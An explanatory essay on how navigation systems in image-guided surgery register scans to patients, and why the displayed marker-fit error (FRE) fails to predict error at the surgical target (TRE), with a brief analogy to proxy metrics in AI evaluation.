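# When a convenient validation metric fails to predict error where it matters: image-guided surgery and AI evaluation

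## How image-guided surgery lines up a scan with a patient

In image-guided surgery, a computer tracks the surgeon's instrument and shows its position on a scan of the patient, usually a CT or MRI scan taken before the operation. Neurosurgeons call their version neuronavigation. *Neuronavigation. Principles. Surgical technique* (Ivanov and Ciurea, 2009) compares it to a car's GPS, which a driver needs far more in a strange city than on familiar streets. Neuronavigation is now standard in most operations inside the skull, according to *Automatic Image Registration Provides Superior Accuracy Compared with Surface Matching* (Frisk, Jensdottir and colleagues, 2024).

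Image-guided surgery began with a rigid "stereotactic" frame around the patient's head, which surgeons used as a ruler. *Introduction to Fiducial Registration for Medical Applications* (Fitzpatrick, 2015) recounts that they had no other option for about forty years from 1947. In 1986 a group at Dartmouth replaced the frame with markers, a tracked instrument and a computer display. They hoped to get within 1 mm of the target but got within 5 mm.

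Image-guided surgery depends on registration, which means computing the rotation and shift that line up the scan with the patient's body. The scan and the operating room have different coordinate systems, so the computer cannot draw the instrument on the image without registration. If the registration is off by a few millimetres, the instrument appears a few millimetres from its true position, but the image looks just as sharp.

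### One operation, step by step

A patient has a small tumour deep in the brain. The day before surgery, staff stick fiducial markers on the patient's scalp. These mark points that staff can locate both in the scan and on the patient. The two Dutch hospitals in *Current accuracy of surface matching compared to adhesive markers in patient-to-image registration* routinely used five to seven markers. Ivanov and Ciurea wanted at least six and preferred 12 to 15, placed at different heights and never all in one line. They also suggested inking the centre of each marker on the skin, in case one fell off before the operation.

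The patient then has the scan with the markers on. Afterwards, a person or the software records the position of each marker's centre in the scan's coordinates.

In the operating room, the surgeon fixes the patient's head in a clamp and attaches a small reference frame to the clamp. The frame carries reflective spheres or lights that an infrared camera can track. Medtronic's *Synergy Cranial Optical Pocket Guide* (2010), the manual for one such system, puts the camera about 1.75 m away. The surgeon then holds the tip of a tracked pointer in the centre of each marker for two seconds, which produces a second list of the markers' positions, this time in the coordinates of the room. Three markers are mathematically enough, according to *Point-Based Registration*, teaching notes from University College London's MPHY0026, but Medtronic requires four.

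Now the computer fits one list to the other. Write xᵢ for the position of marker i in the scan and yᵢ for its position on the patient. The computer looks for the rotation R and the shift t that make this quantity, averaged over all N markers, as small as possible:

(1/N) Σ |R xᵢ + t − yᵢ|²

Each term is the squared distance between a marker on the patient and the position where the transformation places the matching marker from the scan. The transformation is rigid, so the distance between any two points stays the same, which suits a skull.

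Fitzpatrick's solution first subtracts each list's average position from its points, so that both sets centre on zero. It then multiplies the two centred lists together to get a three-by-three matrix. A standard factorisation of that matrix, the singular value decomposition, gives the rotation. The shift is the one that moves the rotated average of the scan markers onto the average of the patient markers. Researchers published twelve solutions to this problem between 1952 and 1991, and Fitzpatrick's version takes six lines of code.

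When the markers lie almost in a single plane, a mirror image of the scan can fit them better than any true rotation does, but it puts points elsewhere in the head far from their correct positions. A correct algorithm rules out the mirror image and accepts the worse fit to the markers.

The fit minimizes the sum of squared distances rather than the plain sum because, under certain assumptions, this gives the maximum-likelihood estimate of the true transformation. The assumptions are that the errors in locating the markers are normally distributed, independent of one another, equally large at every marker, and have no preferred direction. These assumptions can fail if the scalp stretches.

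The surgeon tests the result by touching at least three recognisable points, such as the tip of the nose, and checking whether the crosshairs on the screen land on the same spots. Staff then drape the patient and swap the reference frame for a sterile one. From then on, whenever the pointer moves, the computer runs the transformation in reverse, from the room to the scan, and moves the crosshairs across three slices through the head to guide the surgeon. The calculation treats the head as one solid object, so if brain tissue shifts after the surgeon opens the skull, the scan on the screen does not shift with it.

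Many hospitals now do without markers. Frisk and colleagues note that most commercial systems match the surface of the face instead. The surgeon traces the nose, brow and forehead with a pointer or laser, and the computer fits the traced points to the skin in the scan. This fit also leaves a residual that a system can display. The classical theory of registration error deals with markers, which are simpler because each point in one list has a known match in the other.

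### Three errors

A street map lies on a table beside a tracing of it on clear film. Somebody has stuck pins into the map at four street corners and drawn dots at the same corners on the film, but the pins and dots are all slightly misplaced. A cloth now covers the map so that only the pins stick out. To find a fountain under the cloth, a searcher slides and turns the film until the four dots sit as close as possible to the four pins, then looks where the film shows the fountain.

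Aligning a scan with a patient involves three kinds of error. Each marker's recorded position, both in the scan and on the patient, is off from its true position by a small, unknown amount. After the alignment, small gaps remain between the matching markers, and these can be measured. The third error is the distance between the target's position in the aligned scan and its real position inside the patient, which is the only one the surgeon cares about.

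The fiducial localization error, or FLE, is the distance between a marker's true position and its measured one. It arises both in the scan and on the patient. *Image-to-Patient Registration in Computer-Assisted Surgery of Head and Neck* (Taleb, Guigou and colleagues, 2023) traces it to causes including the coarseness of the scan, the contrast between a marker and its background, and the skill of the person with the pointer. The true FLE of a given marker is unknown, so engineers can only estimate its typical size by repeating the measurement, as MPHY0026's *Registration Metrics* stresses.

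The gap between dots and pins corresponds to the fiducial registration error (FRE), the root-mean-square distance between matched markers after registration. The fit minimises the square of the FRE. If four markers end up 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 mm from their partners, the mean of the squared distances is 1.26 mm² and the FRE is 1.12 mm.

Target registration error (TRE) is the distance, after registration, between where the system places a target and where the target actually is. A target is any point not used in the fit. TRE varies within one head. A slight rotation error moves points more the further they are from the axis of rotation, a lever effect that *Digital 3D Technology in Pediatric Surgical Oncology* describes. An error of one degree moves a point 10 cm from the axis by about 1.7 mm.

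Image-guided surgery is older than the current terms for its errors. Engineers used to speak of "shift", "angular" or "alignment" error, without agreed definitions. Fitzpatrick's group at Vanderbilt University explained the idea of TRE in a 1992 paper and published all three current terms together the next year.

### Why the screen shows one error and not the other

The computer can report FRE as soon as the fit is done, without any extra measurements, because it already has both lists of marker positions and has just minimised the distance between them. Taleb and colleagues call FRE the only indicator of accuracy that a team can measure during registration.

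Measuring TRE requires knowing the target's true position independently of the navigation system. This is difficult because the tumour lies under bone and healthy brain, which is also why the surgeon wanted navigation. If a second method could show the tumour's position just as precisely and conveniently, the surgeon would use that method instead.

Measuring TRE in patients takes extra work. Frisk and colleagues put four tiny screws into each patient's skull through small cuts, took a scan during the operation, and compared each screw's position in that scan with the position that the navigation system gave when the surgeon touched it. The targets were still screws in bone, not the tumour. In *Toward augmented reality in laparoscopic liver surgery using electromagnetic tracking*, the team swept an ultrasound probe over the whole tumour, built a three-dimensional image from the sweep, outlined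 the tumour in it and took the centre as the true position. To calculate FRE in the same operations, the team needed only the three to six landmarks it had touched anyway. *Influence of surgical position and registration methods on clinical accuracy* reports that some investigators have only estimated TRE because they could not determine its exact value in a living brain.

Manufacturers can avoid the difficulty by testing on a phantom, a physical model of the anatomy with targets in known places. Medtronic's *StealthStation S8 Cranial EM Pocket Guide* gives a mean positional error of 2.0 mm or less, which the company measured on a phantom. That figure describes the system under test conditions, so a surgeon cannot use it to tell whether registration went well on a particular patient.

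The surgeon can see the error at the markers (FRE) but not at the tumour (TRE), so it is easy to treat FRE as a measure of TRE. Both are in millimetres, and FRE appears just when the surgeon must decide whether to go ahead. It also seems reasonable to expect that a scan that lines up with the head at seven places will line up at an eighth. Paraskevopoulos and co-authors observed that most systems calculate and display a root-mean-square registration error, and that surgeons often use it as feedback on accuracy. Gene Barnett, a neurosurgeon at the Cleveland Clinic whom Fitzpatrick quotes, said that "surgeons want to believe that what they see is what they get" and found crisp crosshairs and errors given to hundredths of a millimetre seductive.

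Fitzpatrick (2009) proved in *Fiducial registration error and target registration error are uncorrelated* that, under standard assumptions about marker error, a smaller fiducial registration error than usual does not indicate a smaller error at the target. The paper calls it natural for a surgeon to assume that it does.

Some systems display a more elaborate figure. With one of the registration methods in Medtronic's 2010 guide, the screen shows a "predicted error" in millimetres, and the software will not start navigation if the value exceeds 5.0. It also draws a "sphere of accuracy" on the image of the head. Green circles mark where it estimates the error at 1 mm or less, and yellow circles mark where it estimates 2 mm or less. The surgeon is supposed to make sure that the area of interest lies inside. This looks much closer to TRE, since it depends on the location in the head. The guide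 gives no formula for either display, but Fitzpatrick's lecture includes pictures of such zones on a phantom with four markers. The zones were small when one marker was in the wrong place and grew once the operator had touched it again correctly. That suggests that the fit of the markers enters the calculation, in which case the zones are partly FRE in another form.

### From a number on the screen to an injured patient

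FRE is a proxy metric, a quantity that people measure because it is convenient, in place of the one that matters. The one that matters is the target error, which is the error at the place, task or population where a mistake has consequences. In surgery, the target error is TRE. Harm is the damage that may result from the target error, so a displayed FRE is two steps removed from an injury.

The harm from a target error depends on its size, the procedure, and whether anyone notices it. Taleb and colleagues put the limit at 2 mm for stereotactic brain procedures and 0.5 mm for cochlear implants, where the surgeon drills close to the facial nerve. In cataract surgery the limit is 0.1 mm or less. A TRE of 1.5 mm is therefore acceptable in a brain biopsy but dangerous in cochlear implant surgery. In one of Frisk and colleagues' patients, the target error grew by 21 mm after draping, most likely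 because staff had remounted the reference frame wrongly. The team noticed a problem and stopped using the navigation.

A proxy metric is decoupled when its value gives little or no information about the target error or the harm in the comparison at hand. The same metric could be useless to a surgeon who wants to know whether today's registration is a bad one (a within-system comparison) but quite informative to a hospital that wants to know which of two products is worse on average (a between-system comparison).

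People who evaluate AI systems also use convenient metrics, such as scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule. They measure how often a model declines harmful test requests (its refusal rate) and how often adversarial prompts get it to produce disallowed output (the attack success rate). During training, developers often rely on a reward model, which predicts which answers people would prefer. None of these metrics directly measures the errors that a patient, a programmer or a bank's customer will later encounter, and testing is needed to find out which of them predict those errors as poorly as FRE predicts error in surgery.

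The surgical team measures FRE at points chosen because they were easy to locate, and the fit has already made FRE as small as possible before anyone reads it. AI benchmark items are often chosen for a similar convenience, since somebody had to be able to write and grade them. A reward model's score resembles FRE more closely, because training against the model pushes the score up much as the fit pushes FRE down.

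Everyone agrees that TRE is a distance between two points, and researchers can measure it with enough screws and scans. The comparison with AI is limited because people may disagree about what an AI system's target error is. Anyone who says an AI score is decoupled from error therefore has to specify which error, in which use, and whether the score is meant to identify bad cases or the worse system.

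## The proof that marker fit does not reveal error at the target

During a sabbatical in 1991, Fitzpatrick tried to work out how errors in locating the markers lead to an error at the target, but failed. Four years later he remembered perturbation theory, a method from quantum physics for problems that nobody can solve exactly. It assumes that a disturbance is small and keeps only the effects proportional to it. He and his students Jay West and Calvin Maurer applied it to registration, competing with a laboratory in London, and published in 1998.

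The work comes down to two short formulas. Both describe averages over many registrations with the same equipment and the same arrangement of markers. The first is for the fit:

mean FRE² = (1 − 2/N) · FLE²

N is the number of markers. FLE² is the mean squared error in locating a marker, with the errors in the scan and on the patient combined. The second formula is for the error at a target:

mean TRE² ≈ (FLE²/N) · [1 + ⅓ (d₁²/f₁² + d₂²/f₂² + d₃²/f₃²)]

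The markers' principal axes are three perpendicular lines through their average position, along the directions in which the markers are most and least spread out. For each axis, d is the target's distance from it and f is the markers' root-mean-square distance from it, so d/f measures how far out the target lies relative to the markers.

The 1 in the bracket comes from the error in the shift. Averaging the errors of N markers leaves an error of about FLE/√N in the position of their centre, which displaces every point in the head equally. The three fractions come from errors in the rotation, one for each axis. Markers farther from an axis determine the rotation about it more precisely, which is why f is in the denominator. The d is in the numerator because a rotation error displaces a point more the farther it is from the axis.

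Only the second formula contains d or f. Average FRE depends on the number of markers and how precisely staff locate them, but not on where the markers or the target are.

### The same fit with very different errors

Suppose FLE is 2 mm. Four markers sit at the corners of a horizontal square with 100 mm sides, and the target is 100 mm below the centre of the square. With four markers, mean FRE² is half of FLE², or 2 mm², so FRE is 1.41 mm.

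Two of the axes in the TRE formula lie in the plane of the square, parallel to its sides. Each marker is 50 mm from each of these axes and the target is 100 mm from each, so both fractions equal 4. The third axis runs straight down through the target, so d is zero and rotation about that axis does not move the target. The bracket comes to 1 + 8/3, or 3.67. FLE²/N is 1 mm², so TRE² is 3.67 mm² and TRE is 1.9 mm.

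If the square shrinks to 30 mm, each marker is only 15 mm from the two horizontal axes, both fractions rise to 44, and TRE becomes 5.5 mm. The typical rotation error about each horizontal axis rises from two-thirds of a degree to more than two degrees, but FRE is still 1.41 mm.

(The flatness of the square is not the trouble. Fitzpatrick compared a square with a tetrahedron whose sides were equally long, and the square did as well or better. Placing markers at different heights helps only if it spreads them further apart.)

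Changing the number of markers makes FRE and TRE move in opposite directions. With FLE still at 2 mm and the target at the markers' centre, the formulas give:

| Markers | FRE (mm) | TRE at the centre (mm) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| 4 | 1.41 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 1.63 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 1.79 | 0.63 |

Three markers have nine coordinates between them, and the computer has six quantities to adjust (three for the shift and three for the rotation), so adjusting them can absorb most of the noise. With ten markers there are thirty coordinates but still only six adjustments, so more of the noise shows up in FRE, which rises towards FLE. The extra measurements also make the registration more accurate, so a surgeon who removed markers until the displayed FRE looked good would make the operation less accurate.

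### Averages and single operations

Since FLE appears in both formulas, a little algebra eliminates it:

mean TRE² ≈ mean FRE²/(N − 2) · [1 + ⅓ (d₁²/f₁² + d₂²/f₂² + d₃²/f₃²)]

This formula relates FRE to TRE only on average, so it does not contradict the results above. An engineer can set up a system as a surgeon would use it, repeat the registration many times, average the squared FRE, calculate FLE from that average and predict the typical TRE at any point, as Fitzpatrick recommends. The formula does not justify predicting a patient's TRE from the FRE of a single registration.

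Even the legitimate use is easy to get wrong. Wang, Dona and colleagues (2021), in *Fiducial detection and registration for 3D IMRT QA with organ‐specific dose information*, registered two kinds of scan of a plastic block that records radiation dose. They used four markers, measured an FRE of 0.62 mm and reported an FLE of 0.44 mm, citing the first formula. But that formula always makes FLE larger than FRE, and with four markers it gives 0.88 mm. Multiplying by the factor instead of dividing by it gives 0.44 mm. Any TRE calculated from that figure would be half what the theory predicts.

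The theory also covers the gap at each individual marker. Fitzpatrick, West and Maurer (1998), in *Derivation of expected registration error for point-based rigid-body registration*, found that registration accuracy is generally worst near the markers that align best, a conclusion they called surprising. This happens because the mean squared gap at any one marker and the mean squared registration error at that spot add up to FLE² (under the same assumptions as before), so the error is larger where the gap is smaller.

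For example, suppose four markers are at the corners of a 30 mm square and a fifth is in the same plane, 100 mm from the square's centre in a direction parallel to one side. FLE is again 2 mm. The lone marker will typically have the smallest gap, 1.17 mm, yet the registration error at its location is 1.62 mm. At the two corners of the square nearest to it, the gap is 1.68 mm and the registration error only 1.08 mm. The lone marker strongly affects the rotation and has no nearby markers to offset its measurement error, so the fit follows its measured position closely, error included. The clustered markers have different measurement errors, so the fit can't match them all closely and their gaps are larger, but it averages those errors, which makes the registration more accurate there.

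After registration, Medtronic's StealthStation labels the marker with the largest gap "Marginal", with an asterisk, which Fitzpatrick reads as a hint to drop it. He simulated 1,000 registrations and found that dropping that marker lowered mean FRE but raised mean TRE. He has no proof that this always happens, but says that every simulation has come out the same way.

### The independence proof

Fitzpatrick proved in 2009 that, with the equipment, markers and target fixed, registrations with lower FRE do not tend to have lower TRE. Both errors still vary by chance from one registration to the next under these conditions, and the formulas had left open the possibility that they vary together.

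A simplified example with two markers on a ruler illustrates most of the idea. The computer can adjust only the shift along the ruler. The errors in locating the two markers are a and b, positive to the right. The best-fitting shift and the position of every target are then wrong by the average of the two errors, (a + b)/2. The gap left at each marker is half the difference between the errors, |a − b|/2.

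If both errors are 1 mm to the right, the gap is zero and the target is off by 1 mm. If one error is 1 mm to the right and the other 1 mm to the left, the gap is 1 mm and the target error is zero. The gap depends on the difference between the two errors, while the target error depends on their sum. When the errors a and b are independent draws from the same normal distribution, their sum and difference are also independent, so the gap gives no information about the target error.

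The argument for a real registration takes the same route in more dimensions:

1. Write down the localization errors of all N markers, three coordinates each. These 3N numbers form a single arrow in a space of 3N dimensions. With four markers there are 12.

2. A small movement of the whole marker set shifts every marker in a definite pattern. There are six basic patterns, one for each shift and one for each rotation, so rigid movements account for six of the 3N directions.

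3. The least-squares fit splits the arrow into two perpendicular parts. The part along the six directions looks exactly like a real movement of the head. The computer has no way to tell it from one, so it follows it. No rigid movement can imitate the other part, which stays behind as gaps between the markers.

4. TRE depends only on the first part, because the mistake in the registration is precisely that imaginary movement, carried over to the target. FRE depends only on the second part. It is the length of the leftover arrow divided by √N.

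5. If the errors are normal, independent, equally large at every marker and equally large in every direction, the cloud of possible arrows is perfectly round. Perpendicular parts of a round normal cloud are statistically independent. TRE and FRE are therefore independent.

In matrix notation, let e be the arrow of errors, C the matrix whose six columns are the movement patterns, and C⁺ its pseudo-inverse, which performs the least-squares fit. The false movement is C⁺e and the residual is (I − CC⁺)e. If every coordinate has variance σ², the covariance between the false movement and the residual is σ²(C⁺ − C⁺CC⁺), which is zero for any matrix C, so the two are uncorrelated for any number or layout of markers.

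Counting directions also explains the first formula, because the residual contains 3N − 6 of the 3N equal shares of the noise, or a fraction of 1 − 2/N.

Because step 4 involves the whole residual, the result applies to any score computed from the gaps, not only FRE. The largest gap and the pattern of gaps are just as uninformative about error at the target.

The proof holds "to first order", meaning that it treats a small rotation as if it moved each point along a straight line rather than an arc. For the 100 mm square above, this approximation changes the target's position by less than a hundredth of a millimetre. Fitzpatrick also simulated the exact problem. His lecture gives an example with four markers on top of the head, a target near the base of the skull and an FLE of 1 mm. Over 100,000 registrations, the correlation between FRE and TRE was 0.004, compared with the 0.003 or so that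 chance alone would typically produce.

FRE and TRE both vary from one registration to the next. With four markers and an FLE of 2 mm, about two registrations in three give an FRE between 1.0 and 1.8 mm. *The distribution of target registration error in rigid-body point-based registration* (2001) extends the formula for average TRE to its whole distribution. Under that theory, with the 100 mm square and the target 100 mm below it, TRE exceeds 3 mm in about one registration in 13, whether the screen shows an FRE of 1.0 mm or 1.8 mm. Fitzpatrick advises surgeons never to treat a lower-than-usual FRE as a reason to cut closer to an artery than they usually would.

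### Uneven noise

The proof depends heavily on step 5, which real equipment does not satisfy. According to *Fiducial-Based Registration with Anisotropic Localization Error*, even the best modern tracking systems have errors two or three times greater in one direction than in the other two. For optical trackers, that direction is the camera's line of sight, according to Western University's course notes *Errors in Rigid Registration*.

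Suppose that marker b on the ruler is three times as noisy as marker a. A large gap now usually means that b is badly wrong, and because the shift is a plain average, b's error also moves the target. The correlation between the gap and the target error is then about 0.6. The shape of the noise also matters. In an artificial case where separate coin tosses decide whether each marker's error is 1 mm to the left or to the right, a better fit means a larger target error. The target is off by 1 mm when the gap is zero and exactly right when the gap is 1 mm.

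*General Approach to First-Order Error Prediction in Rigid Point Registration* (Danilchenko and Fitzpatrick, 2011) extended the theory to noise that varies across markers and directions. It showed that independence holds again if the computer weights the markers ideally, giving each one less weight in the directions where its measurements are noisier. On the ruler, the squared gap at a gets nine times the weight of the squared gap at b. The best shift then depends much more on a than on b, and the correlation falls from 0.6 to zero. The weighting makes the cloud of errors round again, so the earlier proof applies.

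Commercial systems do not weight their markers, though, and for these Danilchenko and Fitzpatrick relied on simulations instead of a theorem. They generated marker positions and noise at random and found that the correlation was also negligible without weighting. This supports the general claim, but only for the arrangements they generated. As the ruler example shows, one marker much worse than the rest can create a correlation, which is why FRE is still of some use for detecting a marker that has moved. They concluded that manufacturers and surgeons should treat measures of fit as estimates of accuracy only with "extreme caution".

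The rule that FRE does not depend on the layout of the markers can also fail with real instruments. *Optimization of Registration Performance Metrics* (2016) describes work by Franaszek and Cheok at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology on robots rather than patients. They measured 125 marker positions and 16 separate test points in a space about 3 m across, using a laser tracker, a motion capture system and a third system for measuring large objects. They then registered the instruments to one another with millions of different sets of four markers.

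The markers' positions affected the fit, contrary to the first formula. The correlation between the fit and the error at the test points was −0.001 for the motion capture system against the laser tracker, 0.006 for the motion capture system against the third system, and 0.38 for the third system against the laser tracker.

These figures do not directly test the 2009 proof, which is about random noise with a fixed layout. Franaszek and Cheok compared different layouts and averaged repeated measurements, which removes most of the random noise. Their experiment shows that when errors are uneven and partly repeatable, the correlation need not be zero and depends on the instrument.

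### When the size of the marker error changes

The 2009 proof applies to "a given system with a given level" of FLE. When FLE varies, FRE and TRE are correlated even if the noise is well behaved, because both are proportional to FLE on average. If FLE is 1 mm in some operations and 4 mm in others, the second group will tend to have both worse fits and larger target errors.

Fitzpatrick suspects that people believe FRE and TRE are correlated because they look at registrations with different levels of FLE together. He simulated registrations at FLE levels of 2, 4, 6 and 8 and overlaid the four plots. In the combined plot, TRE appears to rise with FRE, although FRE gives no information about TRE at any one level. For four markers with a target at their centre, the theoretical correlation is about 0.56 when the four levels are mixed equally.

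He presents this as the explanation of a mistake, but it also limits his result. The 2009 paper concludes that the fit gives no information about accuracy for the individual patient, which is true if FLE is the same for every patient. In a hospital FLE probably varies, because scans, scalps and the people holding the pointer differ. An unusually high FRE is then weak evidence of a high FLE, and so of a larger TRE.

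The evidence is weak because a handful of markers gives a poor estimate of FLE. Suppose that FLE is 1.5 mm in half the patients and 2.5 mm in the other half. With four markers and a target at their centre, the correlation between FRE and TRE across all patients is 0.32, so FRE accounts for about a tenth of the variation in TRE. That is too weak to guide a surgeon, but it means that a study that pools patients, surgeons or devices may find a modest correlation without contradicting the proof.

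A hospital choosing between two navigation systems can average FRE over many patients, which removes the chance variation that dominates a surgeon's single reading. If both systems use the same number of markers in the same places, and their errors are random, the one with the lower average FRE has the lower FLE and therefore the lower average TRE. FRE can thus help the hospital compare systems, even though it does not predict target error from one use of the same system to the next.

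The conditions are strict, however. If one system uses three markers and the other ten, FRE ranks them in the wrong order, as the table above shows. If one system spreads its markers across the head and the other clusters them on the forehead, the two may have the same FRE even though one has nearly three times the target error of the other, as with the two squares.

The other condition is that the errors are random. No measure of fit can detect a systematic error, meaning one that all the measured points share. Western University's notes give the example of a pointer with a miscalibrated tip, which shifts every marker reading in the same way, and state that registration accuracy does not suffer. This is true if the surgeon then navigates with the same pointer held at the same angle, because the offset cancels. With a different instrument, the whole offset would appear at the target, but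 FRE would be the same.

### A stronger claim by Shamir and Joskowicz

Shamir and Joskowicz (2011), in *Geometrical analysis of registration errors in point-based rigid-body registration using invariants*, seem to deny that the size of FLE matters. They report that for "realistic FLE classes", FRE and TRE are uncorrelated whatever the target, the number of markers, their layout and the distribution of the FLE's magnitude. But Fitzpatrick's superimposed plots, which differ only in the magnitude of FLE, show a clear correlation between FRE and TRE.

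They cannot both be true of the same kind of noise. When errors are random and independent from marker to marker, and only their overall size changes between patients, the two formulas imply that FRE and TRE rise together. The claim must therefore depend on its restriction to certain classes of error, which Shamir and Joskowicz call "FLE-FRE invariant". Presumably this means that within such a class the localization errors can change while FRE stays the same.

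Suppose, for example, that adhesive markers are placed on a loose scalp, and between the scan and the operation the skin slides over the skull in one piece, taking all the markers with it. The distances between the markers do not change, so the fit is perfect whether the skin slides 1 mm in one patient or 5 mm in another, but the target is off by about 1 mm in the first patient and 5 mm in the second. FRE does not respond to any of these slides, so it makes no difference how often large ones occur compared with small ones. The claim about magnitude is correct if it is read as a claim about errors that the markers share, whereas Fitzpatrick's mixture concerns errors that they do not share.

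An earlier paper, *Worst case analysis of target localization errors* (Joskowicz, 2009), supports this reading by proving that FRE and TRE are independent "in the worst case" of the unknown localization error. A worst-case proof shows that such errors are possible but doesn't establish how often they occur. The 2011 paper goes further and describes its classes of error as realistic. It also reports simulations on clinical data in which the correlation stayed low for errors that were only close to those classes.

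Both papers extend the result to the TRE that Fitzpatrick's formula predicts. This matters for any display that combines today's FRE with the position of the target, as Medtronic's coloured zones may do. Such a display correctly shows that the base of the skull is riskier than a point just under the markers. But for a fixed target and a fixed set of markers, the predicted error is today's FRE multiplied by a constant that depends on their geometry, so the display cannot show whether this registration is worse than the last one.

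Shamir and Joskowicz conclude more cautiously than Fitzpatrick did in 2009, writing that FRE and the predicted error "may not always be used as surrogates" for TRE. Their wording fits the mathematics better, because how much FRE reveals about TRE depends on whether the errors in a particular operating room are mostly independent or mostly shared, and on how much their size varies between patients.

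## Measurements in simulations, phantoms and patients

The independence proof assumes that marker errors are random and have the same typical size in every registration. Both assumptions can fail in a hospital, so only measurement can settle how well a displayed FRE predicts TRE in practice. Researchers running a simulation know exactly where the target is but have to invent the marker errors. The errors are real in plastic heads and in patients, but the target's position is hard to establish.

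### Simulations

In *Are fiducial registration error and target registration error correlated?*, Thompson, Dowrick and colleagues (2021) used a browser program they had written for teaching. The user clicks on a scan to place markers. The program adds a random error to each marker on the patient's side, registers the two sets and reports FRE and TRE. For each new target, it picks a typical size for the marker errors, between 0.5 and 5 pixels.

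There was no statistically significant relationship between FRE and TRE in 205 registrations. There was also none in 213 registrations where the noise was three times as large in one direction as in the other two, which resembles the noise of an optical camera.

The first result is a little surprising, because the size of the marker errors differed between targets, so FRE and TRE should have tended to rise and fall together. The plot of the 205 registrations does slope slightly upwards, but the way people use the program probably hid most of the effect. Users keep adding markers for the same target, and each extra marker tends to raise FRE and lower TRE. They can also place markers almost in a straight line, which can produce a low FRE with an extreme TRE. The significance test also treats the registrations as independent, although a user who places ten markers for one target generates eight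 registrations that share most of their markers. The simulation therefore suggests that FRE is a poor guide when the marker layout and the noise both change, whereas the proof applies to a fixed layout and noise level.

The program also uses Fitzpatrick's formula to calculate the expected TRE, which did relate significantly to the actual TRE. The program gives the formula the true size of the marker errors, which a navigation system can only estimate.

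For a third set of 201 registrations, Thompson and colleagues added a systematic error by shifting all the markers in each registration by the same offset, up to half a pixel in each direction. Average TRE was higher than before, while FRE stayed similar. Theory predicts that TRE would rise, but the size of the increase is doubtful. By the standard formulas, adding such a small offset to marker errors of up to 5 pixels should raise average TRE by only about 5 per cent, which would be hard to see in 200 widely scattered registrations. Much of the visible difference may have been chance.

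Five students also played a game in which they registered a target with up to six markers and then chose how wide a margin to destroy around it. They could score up to 1,000 points for destroying the whole target, minus a penalty for destroying healthy tissue, and scored below zero if they missed any of the target. Each student had four practice attempts with the true TRE shown, then sixteen with one of four other figures shown instead (the actual FRE, the expected FRE, the expected TRE or the expected FLE).

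Scores were highest with the true TRE, even though those attempts came first, and students who saw only the expected FLE seemed to leave part of the target untreated more often. With 20 attempts for each figure, none of the differences was statistically significant. Thompson and colleagues estimated that, if the pattern held, they would need 15 more players to confirm the advantage of the true TRE and 30 more to confirm the disadvantage of the FLE. The game is worth repeating on that scale because it tests how the error figure people see affects their decisions, which measuring target error alone cannot show.

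### Phantoms

In a phantom study, the errors come from a real camera, pointer and hand. For *Comparative study of application accuracy of two frameless neuronavigation systems* (2011), Paraskevopoulos, Unterberg and colleagues built a phantom from a transparent skull with eight targets inside it and two on its side. They covered the skull with silicone gel and artificial skin so that the markers could shift as they do on a scalp. An industrial measuring machine located the targets to within 0.005 mm. The team then navigated to the targets with two commercial systems, made by Stryker and BrainLAB, and repeated each series of measurements ten times.

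After registration with markers, the average error at the targets was 1.45 mm with Stryker and 1.27 mm with BrainLAB. The target error had no detectable relation to the root-mean-square error or the largest gap at any single marker, both of which Stryker's system displays, or to the precision estimate in BrainLAB's log files.

Two other BrainLAB figures were related to the target error. The first was the "pointer to target" distance, which the system shows while the pointer is touching a target that the team has marked in the scan. This distance measures the target error itself, but a surgeon can only obtain it where the pointer can reach. The second was the log-file value after surface matching, which was strongly related to the target error, although Stryker's equivalent figures were not. The theory of marker registration does not cover surface matching. With BrainLAB, surface matching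 also gave larger and more scattered errors (2.61 mm on average), and a residual may reveal a badly failed match better than it ranks several good ones.

The paper reports no correlation coefficients, and the team tested many factors without correcting for the number of tests. The team also rejected any Stryker registration with a root-mean-square error above 2.5 mm, so the finding of no relation comes from registrations that already looked acceptable.

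Some errors arose after the computer had calculated its fit. When the team swapped Stryker's instruments for sterile ones after registration, the target error grew by 1.13 mm, possibly because the reference tracker had moved slightly. Covering the tracker with a sterile drape instead added 0.69 mm. One visibly bent pointer added 0.55 mm but still passed the system's validation check.

The person holding the pointer can have the same effect. *The Impact of Operator Experience on the Accuracy of Neuronavigation Systems* describes about 950 measurements on a 3D-printed head by one experienced technician and two novices. All three had similar registration errors, with an average root-mean-square error of 1.7 mm, but the technician's target error averaged 2.9 mm and the novices' 3.9 and 3.5 mm. The likely reason is that the novices held the probe at too oblique an angle when they touched the targets.

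Across all the measurements, the root-mean-square error accounted for 0.6 per cent of the variation in target error. The system also predicts the target error from the fit and the position of the probe, and that prediction accounted for 4.3 per cent. (The paper gives a p-value of 0.876 for the first figure, which cannot be right. With 950 independent measurements it would be about 0.02. They were not independent, since each registration served for eight targets, but the relation is tiny in any case.)

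Predictions of average error do better. In *Experimental validation of predicted application accuracies for computer-assisted (CAS) intraoperative navigation*, Perwög, Bardosi and Freysinger (2017) registered a plastic skull, an anatomical specimen and a volunteer, ten times each with three, five, seven and nine markers. They compared the measured errors at ten or eleven targets with the predictions of several formulas, most of which fell within the range that covered 68 per cent of the measured errors. They also simulated 100,000 registrations for each number of markers, with marker errors of a fixed typical size, and found a negligible correlation between the predicted and measured target errors.

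After publishing a first analysis of the experiment, Perwög and colleagues noticed that the volunteer's markers had shifted by up to 10 mm during some of the series. Only tape had held the volunteer's head to the table, and the head had probably moved. They discarded those series. Such a movement after registration does not change the FRE shown on the screen.

### Patients

Shamir, Joskowicz and colleagues (2009), in *Localization and registration accuracy in image guided neurosurgery*, studied 12 randomly selected patients who had brain surgery with a navigation system. A neurosurgeon located landmarks on each patient's MRI scan and then on the patient with a tracked pointer. Later, in the laboratory, the team picked one landmark as the target, registered the scan using the others, and measured how far off the target was. They repeated this with different choices to generate 612 scenarios.

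The correlation between FRE and TRE was 0.19. TRE had a standard deviation of 1.6 mm in these scenarios, and knowing the FRE would have reduced that to 1.57 mm. Mean FRE was 3.9 mm and mean TRE was 4.1 mm, so a surgeon who took the displayed FRE as the typical TRE would have been about right over the whole series, but in the worst case the two differed by 5.5 mm.

Fitzpatrick's formula for the predicted TRE did better, with a correlation of 0.37, though its predictions were off by as much as 7.3 mm. The target's position relative to the markers changed from scenario to scenario, which gave the formula an advantage it lacks when the markers and the target are fixed.

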